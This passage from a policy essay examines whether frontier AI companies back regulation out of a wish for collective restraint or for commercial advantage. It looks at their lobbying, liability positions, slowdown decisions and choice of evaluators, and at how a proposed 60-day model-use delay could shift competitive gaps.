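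Developers' actions since then illustrate several channels. Amodei's essays set an agenda, and Anthropic gave its draft to a few congressional offices before publishing it. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 elections and later took back $25 million. Mowshowitz describes this as money against regulation. OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal covered the override of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the new system would need. Congress could quickly override state laws without building the rest of the system, which would leave less regulation than before.

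### Restraint or self-interest

If companies want rules mainly because they cannot slow down unless their competitors do too, their proposals should differ from those of companies that want protection from competition or freedom from oversight.

| Question | Expected if the aim is collective restraint | Expected if the aim is commercial advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule burden? | Every developer of the most dangerous models, the proposer included | Challengers more than the proposer |
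| Does the firm accept liability? | Yes | It wants approval to protect it from lawsuits |
| Does it limit its own pace? | A little now, and much more if others must too | Only if the limit costs it little |
| Who chooses the assessors? | The government, or someone else the firm cannot influence | The firm |

On burdens, Anthropic's proposals mostly fit the first column, with distillation as a partial exception. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the safety provisions of a Massachusetts bill while OpenAI and Google opposed them. If strict rules simply enriched incumbents, all three companies should have supported the provisions. Anthropic might still gain from a rule that raised its large rivals' costs more than its own, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory, perhaps because it already does more of what the rule requires.

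Sacks's claim about liability does not match what Anthropic has proposed. Anthropic's June framework rejects any immunity for companies that comply with a federal law. In the November essay, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Amodei wants developers to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This is a significant concession for ordinary accidents, but a smaller one for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company anyway.

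Anthropic's record on slowing down supports both explanations. In February it abandoned a promise to pause, and nine months later it voluntarily delayed a training run by six weeks. In June, between the two events, Gary Marcus called the company's talk of a slowdown "cost-free", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. The delay makes that description harder to defend, though outsiders cannot calculate how much the company lost by waiting. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* notes that any market leader would like its competitors to stop chasing it, but considers Anthropic's leaders sincere because they have worried about these dangers for years. Amodei asked senators for testing and audits in 2023, well before his company led the market.

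Anthropic's position is weakest on the independence of assessors. Its framework would have each developer engage its own evaluator. The company recognised that developers might look for a lenient one, and suggested that an agency could rate evaluators and assign the top-rated ones at random. But in October Cimino was still "thinking through the options". The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one client has a lot to lose by criticising it. The same article notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Neither tie proves that an assessment is wrong, but a government that chose and paid the assessors could prevent them from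 depending on developers for income and screen for indirect ties through their funders.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that it wants common restraint but also wants to control how that restraint applies to itself. There is less evidence about OpenAI. Its delays suggest that it is somewhat willing to lose time for safety, while its clause about rivals and its opposition in Massachusetts suggest that it will not accept every limit. A company's managers can also disagree with one another, so its safety policy and its lobbying position may have different motives.

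### Why the motive does not settle the effect

Doctors campaigned for midwife licensing partly to weaken their competitors, yet fewer mothers died after it was introduced. Even a sincere proposal can fail if it sets the wrong test or gives power to an agency that never uses it. To predict what a licence would do, a legislator has to know whom it binds, what it requires and who enforces it.

Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next. Depending on its details, this rule could shrink, preserve or widen the leader's advantage, even if the proposer's motives are the same. If a challenger is six months behind the leader and the wait applies only to the most capable models, the challenger could close up to two months of the gap each time the leader finishes a new one. If the wait applies to every model above 10^25 FLOP, both developers wait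 and the gap stays about the same. If the 60 days begin only when an assessor is available, and the leader has already hired the best assessors, the gap could grow.

A developer's motives matter more when nobody can check its claims. It knows better than any official how dangerous its unreleased model is, how long a test should take and which safeguards are affordable. It may exaggerate the danger to slow its rivals, or understate it so that it can release its own model. An authority that relied on assessors chosen by the developer would have trouble detecting either.
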